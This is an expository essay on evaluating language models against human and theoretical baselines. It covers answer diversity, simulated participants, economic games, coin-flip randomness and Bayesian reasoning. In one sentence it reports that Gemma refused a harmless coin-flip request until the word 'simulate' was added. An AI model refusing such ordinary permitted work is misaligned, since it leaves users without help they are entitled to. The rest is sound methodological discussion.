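One way to calculate the effective number of answers is to divide 1 by the chance that two people picked at random gave the same answer. That chance is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. If 50% of people say apple, 25% orange and 25% banana, the chance is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, and the effective number is 1/0.375, or about 2.7. With equal shares it would be exactly 3. If apple took 98% and the other two 1% each, it would be about 1.04, even though people still named three fruits.

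Another common formula defines the effective number as 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p·log₂ p is the entropy and p is the share of each answer. For the 50/25/25 split, H is 1.5 and the effective number is about 2.8. This formula gives rare answers more weight. Parikh does not state which formula produced the census figures, but their interpretation is the same with either. The people's answers were as varied as an even split among about nine options, and the models' answers were as varied as an even split between about two.

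### What an even spread would hide

Suppose an evaluator instead used an even spread over 100 familiar trees as the baseline, so that each tree should get 1% of the answers. If we treat people as splitting their answers evenly among nine of these trees and the models as splitting theirs evenly between two, the total variation distance from the baseline is 0.91 for people and 0.98 for the models. A goodness-of-fit test with a reasonable number of answers would reject the baseline for both groups, and judging by the distances, they would seem to fail almost equally badly. But if the models' two trees are among the people's nine, the distance between the two groups is 0.78.

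The result also depends on the length of the list. With 1,000 trees, the distances become 0.991 and 0.998, and nobody can say which list is right.

An even spread would be the right target if the user wanted a word for a password, which should be unpredictable. But someone who asks for a tree doesn't usually need the monkey puzzle to be as likely as the oak. Parikh makes the related point that unusual answers are not an advantage when people's own answers are concentrated on a few options.

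The human baseline also gives a reason to care about the models' lack of variety. If a thousand novelists each ask a friend to suggest an unusual fruit for a market scene, the friends will presumably suggest many different fruits. When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A novelist who consults several models may not get much more variety than one who consults a single model.

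### One model in the place of 106 people

A model that outputs "oak" eight times out of eight might resemble one person with settled habits. But simulations often use a single model to represent every participant.

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, tested whether models could simulate the variation among people on the phonemic fluency task, in which people have one minute to say as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. Their human data came from 106 English speakers given the letter F. Each person produced about 17 valid words on average, and together they produced 476 different words, 201 of which came from only one person. No theory predicts figures like these, so an evaluator can only get them by measuring people.

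The study, since updated with newer models, covers 34 models in 45 configurations, which differ in settings such as whether the model reasons before it answers. Each configuration played all 106 people in separate requests. The prompt gave the person's age, education and number of correct words, so producing the right number of words showed only that a model could follow instructions. Many still failed, and the researchers compared the variety of words only for the 21 configurations that came within five words of every person's count.

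| | Different words | Words from only one participant |
|---|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, with reasoning | 62 | 8 |

None of the 21 models reproduced the variation between people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest. Its favourite words had much in common with people's, as both favoured short, common words that children learn early. But it did not reproduce the rare words that made one participant different from the next.

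Newer models were often worse, as in the Claude figures. Reasoning reduced the variety in Claude models but increased it slightly in GPT-5.2. Post-training may be part of the problem. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that it moves models away from describing how people behave. If so, a base model might be a better stand-in for people.

Mixing models did not solve the problem either. Qiu and colleagues drew each simulated person's answers from a randomly chosen configuration and repeated this 1,000 times. These mixed groups averaged 179 different words, and the most varied had 214, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. When two models were compared, on average about three quarters of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, so a second model added few new words.

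The study covers one letter in one language, and other prompts might produce more variety. Still, the shortfall is large, and an evaluator who looked only at averages would have missed it.

### The money request experiment of 2024

Economic games also have a theoretical baseline, but it is the wrong target for a researcher who wants to predict players who don't follow it. Between February and April 2024, Gao and colleagues had eight models play the 11–20 game in 1,000 separate sessions each. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four Llama models, all now several generations old.

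Most of the models nearly always requested 19 or 20, and GPT-4 requested 19 every time. GPT-3.5 was the exception; its requests varied even more than those of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. All eight models' requests differed significantly from the students' in a permutation test.

Gao and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence with natural logarithms, which gives it a maximum of 0.69. When the divergence is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the models are between 0.57 and 0.81 from the students, and the game's equilibrium is 0.24 from them. The equilibrium therefore described the students much better than any of the models did, even though the students did not follow it.

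The researchers then tried to make the models more humanlike through prompting. They told the models to think step by step, said that the answer mattered for somebody's career, and translated the game into Chinese, Spanish and German. GPT-4 requested 19 every time, whether the prompt called it a rational player or a human one. Adding the backgrounds of 143 real American participants did not make the models' answers more varied. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly requested numbers close to the samples.

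Giving the models the human data helped more.

| Model and method | Divergence from the students | Significantly different? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules only | 0.72 | Yes |
| GPT-4, with access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | 0.19 | Yes |
| Centaur, trained on many psychology experiments | 0.29 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.04 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.02 | No |

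GPT-4 did not fully match the students even when it could look up the results, and Centaur was slightly further from the students than the equilibrium is. Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o was statistically indistinguishable from them. But it had been trained on a reconstruction of the same 108 choices the researchers used to evaluate it, so its match doesn't show that it could predict the results of another experiment.

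A model may also have seen the human results before anyone fine-tunes it. Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the instructions of two games. The models succeeded 75–100% of the time for a famous game in which players try to guess two thirds of the group's average guess, but almost never for the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues suspect that memorization explains some earlier reports of humanlike play in well-known games.

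### Later work on simulated players

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, had more success with the same game. They wrote prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning and had GPT-4o play under each one. They then looked for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the students' choices. This means finding non-negative weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1 and minimise the distance between P and w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …, where P is the human distribution and Q₁, Q₂, … are the distributions under each prompt. The best mixture matched the students closely.

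Manning and Horton warn that a prompt can make a model closely match human data and still fail in a new setting. Their example is a game in which one player decides how much of $20 to give to another. If people offer between $6 and $9, a prompt that tells the model to offer a random amount in that range fits the data perfectly, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. A prompt that describes the player as self-interested but fair could work in both games. They therefore tested their mixture on games they had not used to build it.

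The largest test used 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 generated variations on the 11–20 game, and 4,500 people each played one. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special prompts, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did. A model can therefore simulate people in new games better than the equilibrium predicts them, but GPT-4o needed human data and a theory of how people reason to do so. Without these, it seems to have predicted people slightly worse than the equilibrium did.

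The answers of more recent language models still vary too little in other games. Saxena and colleagues tested language models on five classic economic games and compared them with "decision models", a new type of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The leading decision models were significantly closer to the distribution of human answers in 79 of 80 comparisons, though the language models were better at giving the typical human answer.

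### Should a model copy people's mistakes?

People make mistakes, and a model that matches them will make the same ones. Critics object that a human baseline therefore rewards a model for being wrong.

Defenders reply that in a simulation, the mistakes are part of what the researcher wants to reproduce. Suppose a tax office tries out a new form on simulated taxpayers. If the simulated taxpayers never misread a question, the office will discover which questions are confusing only when real people get them wrong. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 11–20 game, they deliberately included the students who had guessed.

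Simulating players who make no mistakes can also lead to bad choices in this game. If every simulated opponent plays the equilibrium, a request of 15 looks as good as a request of 17. Against the actual students, a request of 15 earns about 7 shekels less than a request of 17.

This reply works only if the model makes the same mistakes as people, in about the same proportions. A model that gets the game wrong in ways people don't is no better a simulation than one that plays perfectly. Some of the models Gao and colleagues tested treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel *more* than the other.

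The reply also doesn't apply when somebody wants the right answer. A saver who asks how to invest a pension gains nothing from a model that makes the average person's mistakes. And it isn't always clear what counts as a mistake. Tomato was the first vegetable named by 11% of people but made up only 0.2% of the models' answers. As Parikh notes, a tomato is botanically a fruit, so the models may have been right to leave it out, though they would still be poor stand-ins for shoppers.

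Even in a simulation, a researcher may not want the model to reproduce every error in the human data. In the call centre experiment, 25–30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random, judging by how many picked the less flexible job even when it paid $5 less. Saxena and colleagues estimated this inattention and removed it before comparing the models with people. A model that also chose at random a quarter of the time would match the raw data better but would mislead an employer who wanted to know what applicants would accept.

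## The case for reporting both

Even a request as simple as "Flip a fair coin" gives a language model two defensible targets. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, point out that a model meant to match a random process should make heads and tails equally likely on every flip, while one meant to match a person making up coin flips needs a more complicated procedure, because people try to make their flips look random. A fair coin produces TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT equally often, on average once in every 256 sets of eight flips, but most people say TTHTHHTH looks more random.

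A model's distance from one baseline doesn't show how it differs from that baseline. Two models can be equally far from a fair coin's 50/50 split even if one errs the way people do and the other errs in a way no person would. Distance from human behaviour is also ambiguous, because a model can be either more or less random than people.

### Too much alternation and too little

The *alternation rate* is the share of adjacent pairs of flips that differ. HTHHT has four adjacent pairs, three of which differ, so its alternation rate is 75%. A fair coin averages 50%, while people making up random flips average about 60% because they avoid streaks. The example below compares five hypothetical models with these baselines.

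| Model's alternation rate | Compared with a coin | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points too low | 20 points too low |
| 50% | Exact match | 10 points too low |
| 55% | 5 points too high | 5 points too low |
| 60% | 10 points too high | Exact match |
| 70% | 20 points too high | 10 points too high |

The model that alternates 55% of the time does so more often than a fair coin but less often than people. An evaluator would correctly report that it avoids streaks if the coin were the only baseline, or that it produces too many if the human data were.

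The models that alternate 40% and 60% of the time are equally far from the coin, but the 60% model matches people exactly, while the 40% model is further from people than the coin is. Distance from the human rate alone can't distinguish a perfect coin from a model that alternates 70% of the time. Reporting both distances distinguishes every row of the table.

Gaps of 5 points are easy to detect with enough flips. A hundred sequences of 20 flips contain 1,900 adjacent pairs, which gives the alternation rate a standard error of about 1 point. With a single sequence, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the model's rate of 55% would be consistent with either a coin's or a person's.

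Two distances are enough here because there is only one number to measure. In the 11–20 game, which has ten possible requests, very different distributions can have the same two distances, so an evaluator also has to report which requests are too common and which are too rare.

### Coin flips from six models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared the coin flips of six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5) with both baselines. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe current models.

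The prompts were "Flip a coin" and "Flip a fair coin" for single flips, and "Flip 20 coins" and "Flip 20 fair coins" for sequences. Gemma refused until the researchers added the word "simulate". They tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and stopped there because higher temperatures produced too much random text. They took the human figures from earlier experiments.

At a temperature of 1, with the "fair coin" prompts, the share of heads was as follows.

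| | Single flip | First of 20 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The human figure comes from people who made up whole sequences, so it suits the right-hand column better.)

All six models miss the coin baseline by 31 to 50 points, but they differ in how closely they match people. Qwen's single flips and Llama 3.1's first flips came up heads almost exactly as often as people's do. Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 single flips at temperatures up to 1, which in a person would suggest they had misunderstood the question.

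A model can match the human percentage for a different reason. People start with heads 87% of the time when the instructions name heads first, but 67% when they name tails first. Four of the six models started with heads more often when the prompt named tails first. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen rose from 47% with heads named first to 91% with tails named first, and Llama 3 rose from 50% to 80%. Only GPT-3.5, which fell from 76% to 50%, clearly reacted as people do.

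An evaluator who had used only the heads-first wording would have concluded that Qwen was close to a fair coin. Averaged over the two wordings, Qwen started with heads 69% of the time, not far from people's 77%, and its reversed reaction to the wording disappears. (The exact figures are rough, because many replies at this temperature were unusable, including about two thirds of Qwen's.)

### Habits that people have, but more so

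The sequences were also too regular. A fair coin gives exactly four heads in eight flips 27% of the time. People produce this balance more often, and most of the models produced it more often still. In eight flips, a coin alternates 3.5 times on average and people alternate about 4.2 times, but most of the models alternated about five times, even at high temperatures. Three flips of a fair coin all land heads one time in eight, but the models almost never produced three heads in a row. After a single head, GPT-4 assigned a token probability of 0.1% to another head.

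People have all these habits too, but to a much smaller degree. An evaluator who used only the coin as a baseline would see large errors but miss that people err in the same direction. If the evaluator had only the human data, they would see that the models differ from people, but might guess that the models are more random, as one expects of a computer.

Other habits were not human. Llama 3 started 97% of its coin-flip sequences with HTHH, while a fair coin would do this about 6% of the time. Llama 3.1 splits text into tokens the same way but doesn't have this habit, so Van Koevering and Kleinberg trace it to a difference in training.

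They also measured how well a statistical model could predict each flip from the previous seven. The model predicts a probability of heads, and its error is the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The best prediction for a fair coin is always 0.5, so the error is always 0.25. For people's sequences, the lowest error researchers have achieved is slightly above 0.24. The error was lower for most of the language models, so their flips were easier to predict than people's.

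The human figure is about what a 60% alternation rate would produce on its own. Someone who always predicts a 60% chance of a switch has an average error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. But a model that alternates 40% of the time would also score 0.24, so an evaluator who knew only the prediction error would judge a model with too many streaks to be as humanlike as one with too few.

### A humanlike result that depended on spaces

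In another test, the researchers changed only the output format, asking for the flips either as letters separated by spaces or as one unbroken string. They then measured how far the flips were from a coin's and from those produced by participants in an older experiment by Rapoport and Budescu. Those participants seem to have alternated between heads and tails about 63% of the time.

| Model and format | Alternation rate | Distance from people | Distance from a coin |
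|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, spaces | 0.649 | 0.017 | 0.150 |
| Llama 3 8B, no spaces | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4, spaces | 0.682 | 0.050 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4, no spaces | 0.597 | 0.055 | 0.105 |

(The distances must take in more than the alternation rate, since 0.382 is only 0.118 below a coin's 0.5.)

The small version of Llama 3 imitated a person well when it used spaces, but without them it produced more streaks than a coin and was far from both baselines. Llama 3.1 8B changed by almost the same amount. A person probably wouldn't start producing long streaks when told to leave out the spaces.

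If the researchers had tested only the format with spaces and compared the results only with people, they would have had good reason to call Llama 3 humanlike. But the model stopped resembling people in the second format, and the theoretical baseline shows that it did not become more random when this happened, as GPT-4 did.

### When people and models err in opposite directions

Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 10,000 sequences of random digits and compared them with sequences from 37 people in an earlier study. The table gives the share of adjacent digits that form each pattern.

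| Pattern | Random digits | People | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice, such as 4-4 | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One step up, such as 4-5 | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| One step down, such as 5-4 | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

People take too many steps up and down, and ChatGPT-3.5 takes too few. The model is closer to random than people are, so if theory were the only baseline, it would look like a person with a milder bias. On repeats, people and the model err in the same direction, but the model's error is about four times as large. A single overall score for randomness would combine these two results and hide the difference between them.

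### Economic games with several things to measure

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, on three kinds of economic choice. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but the study shows that a model can be close to theory on one measure and close to people on another. The researchers asked each question 100 times and took the human figures from classic experiments. They analysed a model's choices only if it first passed a test showing it could follow the game.

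Six models passed for the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Ross and colleagues described each player's preferences with a standard formula:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The envy parameter α measures how much the player minds getting less than the other, and the guilt parameter β measures how much they mind getting more. Both are zero for a purely self-interested player. If the first player offers $2 out of $10, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the second player and rejecting is worth nothing, so the second player accepts only if α is below one third.

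The models generally showed less envy than people, which put them closer to the self-interested player of economic theory. They were no closer to that player in guilt, which was at least as strong as people's. GPT-4, for example, offered 46% of the money on average.

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the test for gambling. People tend to give unlikely outcomes too much weight. Neither model did this for gains, which is consistent with what theory prescribes, but GPT-4 Turbo did it more than people for losses. In the third task, three models chose between money now and $1,000 later, and all three were more impatient than people. The human baseline was more informative here because economists don't agree on a rational degree of impatience, which depends on interest rates among other things.

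Ross and colleagues concluded that the models were "neither entirely human-like nor entirely economicus-like". They could not rule out that some humanlike answers came from models that had memorised the original studies.

### Rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared people with six newer models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One of their two games was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players split four points each round. A tie gives each player two points. A player who wins with rock gets all four, and a player who wins with paper or scissors gets three, leaving one for the loser.

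In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is an even split, so an evaluator can't tell whether a player has found the equilibrium or is just mixing the moves evenly. The uneven payoffs make these two strategies different. If the other player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then compared with a tie, rock earns an average of 2s − p, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − 2r. In equilibrium, no move can do better than another, so all three averages must be zero. That gives r = s and p = 2s, or 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors.

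Neither people nor models played this way. Both groups chose the three moves about equally often, which is 0.17 from the equilibrium in total variation distance. Judged by these totals, the models missed the theoretical baseline and matched the human one. (The models' instructions didn't state the exact payoffs, only that wins beat ties and ties beat losses. The models had to learn the rest from feedback, and an even split is a sensible way to start.)

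The similarity disappeared when the opponents were simple programs that followed one of two rules 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The table shows the average lead over the program after 50 rounds.

| Program's usual rule | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a win; after a loss, play what beats your last move | +6.3 points | +14.6 points |
| After a win, play what your last move beats; repeat after a loss | +24.7 points | −15.6 points |

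People beat both programs. The models beat one by a wider margin than people did but lost to the other. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to rigidity, since the models kept switching in the same way after a loss while people adapted. A player who stuck to the equilibrium would break even on average against any opponent, so against the program that beat the models, people did better than the equilibrium and the models did worse.

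### An average that matches nobody

The other game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator 10. In a single round, a player earns more points by defecting, whatever the other player does, so in theory neither player should cooperate.

| Rule given to the players | Theory | People who cooperated | Models that cooperated |
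|---|---|---|---|
| There is one round | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| The chance of another round is 0% | 0% | 9% | 33% |
| The chance of another round is 75% | No single answer | 38% | 38% |

The first two rows describe the same game. People treated them the same, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions mentioned the chance of another round. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 38% to 100%. An evaluator could detect this inconsistency from the theory alone, but would need the human data to know that people don't share it.

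In the last row, theory permits both cooperation and defection. If each player cooperates as long as the other does, each expects 4 × 65 = 260 points. A player who defects at once gets 100 points and then an expected 3 × 35 = 105 from mutual defection, or 205 in total. Cooperation can therefore last, but so can defection if both players expect it.

On average, the models cooperated at almost exactly the same rate as people in this condition. But DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 1% of the time, o1 4%, DeepSeek-V3 14%, GPT-4o 37%, Claude 3.7 66% and Claude 3.5 99%. A researcher who used any of them except GPT-4o as a stand-in for people would misestimate the human rate by at least 24 percentage points.

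### Bayes' rule and a double standard

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, September 2026) repeats a 2019 experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the original experiment, Cao and colleagues found that people use statistics about men and women in their own judgements but condemn others for doing the same. They called this *Bayesian hypocrisy*.

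In the first part, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then learned that either the man or the woman had performed surgery and gave a new estimate. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers used the model's own figures to calculate what its second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule.

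Suppose a model puts the probability that the man is the doctor at 67%, and is then told that he has performed surgery. If it rates doctors as ten times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery, the probability should rise to 95%. If it rates the chance of a nurse having performed surgery as zero, the probability should rise to 100%.

Each model did this 420 times, and its answers were close to Bayes' rule, as were those of the 294 people in the original experiment. But people thought that some nurses perform surgery, while the models estimated that exactly 0% do in at least 99% of trials. When Claude gave these figures first, its second estimate was 100% every time. When it gave them last, its median estimate was 95%, slightly too low given its own figures. The models therefore came close to both baselines, but their beliefs were much more rigid than people's.

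In the second part, each model solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, did some unrelated tasks, and then judged a stranger, Person X, who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and had said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were all 2, and Claude's were all 1.

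Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models have the human double standard in a stronger form. The comparison with people supports this, but the comparison with theory complicates it. If nurses never perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it are certainly both doctors, and Person X is wrong. A low accuracy rating is therefore correct given the beliefs the models stated in the first part. This reasoning doesn't apply to people, who thought that some nurses perform surgery, so the same low rating can be consistent with a model's stated beliefs but contradict a person's. The models' stated beliefs don't explain why they also rated the statement as unjust.

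The models' judgements were also less selective than people's. In a pilot study, people were less critical when Person X made the same kind of claim about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models condemned the claim about all three.

One baseline may be enough for evaluating more recent models on simple problems of this kind. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made optimal decisions throughout the simplest statistical tasks with a medium amount of reasoning, but made serious mistakes with reasoning off. When a model matches theory exactly, it differs from people exactly as much as people differ from theory, so also comparing it with people adds no information about the model.

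### Training text as a third baseline

Some researchers object to both baselines because a language model is neither a person nor an ideal reasoner. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that evaluators should start from the problem a model is trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. This suggests that models will do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

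"Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. On a simple cipher that replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. It also counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29, and the number 30 is much more common in text. Tests designed for people could easily miss such weaknesses, because their designers would have little reason to check whether someone who can count 30 letters can also count 29.

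OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better on these tasks. But *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 was still more accurate when the answer was likely.

The obvious way to apply this idea to coin flips is to look for them in the training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched about two million documents from web pages, Wikipedia and a statistics forum, and found at most 17 sequences of ten or more flips. They also counted shorter strings of the letters H and T in six large text collections, where an H followed another H 62–81% of the time. A model that had copied these strings would produce streaks of heads, but the models mostly avoided streaks. The models also didn't seem to recite fixed sequences. When the researchers gave a model the first few flips of a sequence it had produced earlier, its later flips matched the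 original ones only about half the time, as expected by chance.

These findings count against memorisation, but they don't refute McCoy and colleagues. Most of the strings came from computer code and had nothing to do with coins. The 13 sequences on the statistics forum were real examples of coin flips, and they alternated 58% of the time, close to people's 60%. They contain only 161 flips, too few to serve as a baseline. Still, people wrote the training text, so the parts about coins may give much the same baseline as an experiment with people.

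Models may learn from descriptions of randomness as well as from examples. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models to assign patients randomly to a treatment or a control group, the models alternated 66–80% of the time, more than for coin flips. Sequences in text about clinical topics alternate only 33% of the time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg suspect that the models picked up the habit from phrases such as "every other patient". If so, counting sequences could not give the right baseline.

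Training text is also better suited to explaining a deviation than to defining one. McCoy and colleagues still marked GPT-4's answers against the correct decoding, a theoretical baseline, and used the likelihood of the text to predict where the model would fail. Their analysis covered only next-word prediction and left instruction tuning for later work, so it may describe base models better than the post-trained models that most people use.

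## Whether the theory prescribes the right distribution

A theoretical baseline is exact only if its assumptions hold. When a model deviates from the baseline, the model may be at fault, but the evaluator may also have miscalculated what the theory predicts or assumed preferences that the prompt did not specify. Psychologists and economists have disagreed about such cases for decades, mostly in studies of human participants.

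### A fair coin that seems to avoid streaks

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model avoids streaks of heads. She has it write many short sequences of coin flips, works out for each sequence what share of the flips after a head are also heads, and averages these shares. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that a fair coin would average less than the seemingly obvious 50%.

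| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The first two sequences drop out because they have no flip after a head. The shares for the other six add up to 2.5, so the average is 2.5/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

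The coin is fair. Of the eight flips in the table that follow a head, four are heads. The average is too low because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH has two flips that follow a head, both heads, but it counts no more than THT, which has only one, a tail.

An evaluator who collected thousands of three-flip sequences from a model that imitated a coin perfectly would therefore get about 42%, and would wrongly report that the model avoids streaks. Longer sequences reduce the error, and with 20 flips the expected average is 47.4%. Collecting more sequences doesn't reduce the error, but makes the false result look more certain. With 1,000 sequences of 20 flips, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the expected average for a perfect coin is about five standard errors below 50%. The error is larger for longer streaks. Even in sequences of 100 flips, the average share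 of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%.

This mistake affected a famous finding about human irrationality. Basketball players and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots has a "hot hand" and is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported an experiment in which 26 college players took up to 100 shots each. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses. The difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers called the belief a cognitive illusion.

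However, Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring would have an expected difference of −8 percentage points over 100 shots, not zero. When they corrected each player's figure for this, the average difference rose to 13 points and was statistically significant. The players may still overestimate the hot hand, but researchers had compared them with the wrong baseline for three decades.

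An evaluator can largely avoid the error by pooling all the flips that follow a head before calculating the share. She can also use a permutation test, which shuffles the flips within each sequence and recalculates the average many times. If the flips are independent and the chance of heads is constant, every order of the same flips is equally likely, so the shuffled sequences have the same distortion as the originals. *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that such tests control the rate of false alarms exactly, even in small samples. The alternation rate, which Van Koevering and Kleinberg used, doesn't need a correction, because every sequence of 20 flips has 19 adjacent pairs.

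### Why HHHH takes longer to appear than HHHT

In any particular four flips of a fair coin, four heads (HHHH) and three heads followed by a tail (HHHT) are equally likely, though many people feel that HHHH is less likely. But Sun and Wang (2010), in *Gambler's fallacy, hot hand belief, and the time of patterns*, show that someone who keeps flipping will wait 30 flips on average for the first HHHH and only 16 for the first HHHT.

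The first head takes two flips on average. To turn a run of k heads into a run of k + 1, you flip once more, and half the time you get a tail and have to start again. If w(k) is the average wait for k heads in a row, then

w(k+1) = w(k) + 1 + ½·w(k+1), which gives w(k+1) = 2·(w(k) + 1).

With w(1) = 2, the waits for two, three and four heads in a row are 6, 14 and 30 flips on average. HHHT also begins with three heads, which take 14 flips. Another head after that doesn't set you back, because the last three flips are still heads. You only have to wait for a tail, which takes two more flips on average, for a total of 16.

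HHHH and HHHT are equally common in the long run, each appearing about 1.06 times on average in 20 coin flips. But copies of HHHH can overlap, so they come in clusters (a run of six heads contains three), while copies of HHHT cannot. As a result, HHHH appears at least once in only about 47% of 20-flip sequences, compared with about 75% for HHHT (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017, *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception*). A bet on HHHT appearing within 20 flips therefore pays better than the same bet on HHHH, as Farmer, Warren and Hahn point out in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*.

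Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, argue that people's intuitions suit their limited experience of coin flips. People see only finite series, and their short-term memory holds only the last few flips. Someone who remembers whether a pattern appeared, but not how many times, would correctly conclude that HHHH is less likely to appear at all.

They extended the argument to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a tail is due after a run of heads. In *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010), they defended their view that the fallacy is a less serious error than it first appears. Sun and Wang reply that the waiting times don't justify the fallacy at all. After three heads, HHHT takes two more flips on average and HHHH takes 16, but the next flip is still equally likely to be a head or a tail.

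The dispute matters to an evaluator because the same sequences can look biased or nearly random depending on the statistic. Warren and colleagues had 12 students watch 600 random binary digits and then produce 600 of their own in blocks of 20. Runs of four identical digits appeared about 0.7 times per block, well below the expected 1.06. But when the researchers counted only whether each four-digit pattern appeared in a block, the students' results correlated at 0.97 with those of a random process. A second experiment with 72 people gave similar results.

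Still, a high correlation doesn't mean that people's sequences are random. Warren and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the second group's sequences. According to this model, people ended a run of three identical outcomes about 76% of the time before they saw any random sequences and about 62% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether experience explains the intuition. Farmer and colleagues showed everyone the same 200 random outcomes, but in chunks of 5, 10 or 100. Longer chunks give people more chance to see long runs, and the effects on people's later sequences and judgements were strongly in line with Hahn and Warren's account. But in *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018) asked people to rate how likely various patterns were to occur, and the ratings did not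 follow the true probabilities. People mainly preferred patterns that looked random, with frequent alternation, roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, and no obvious order. Two further experiments, which paid people for good choices, gave similar results.

Reimers and colleagues also describe Kareev's explanation for why people alternate too much. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, 252 have exactly five heads, more than any other number of heads. Someone who tries to write a typical sequence may therefore aim for five heads and five tails. Such sequences have an average alternation rate of 5/9, or about 56%, close to the roughly 60% that people produce. Matching the most likely number of heads thus raises the alternation rate above the 50% expected from a fair coin.

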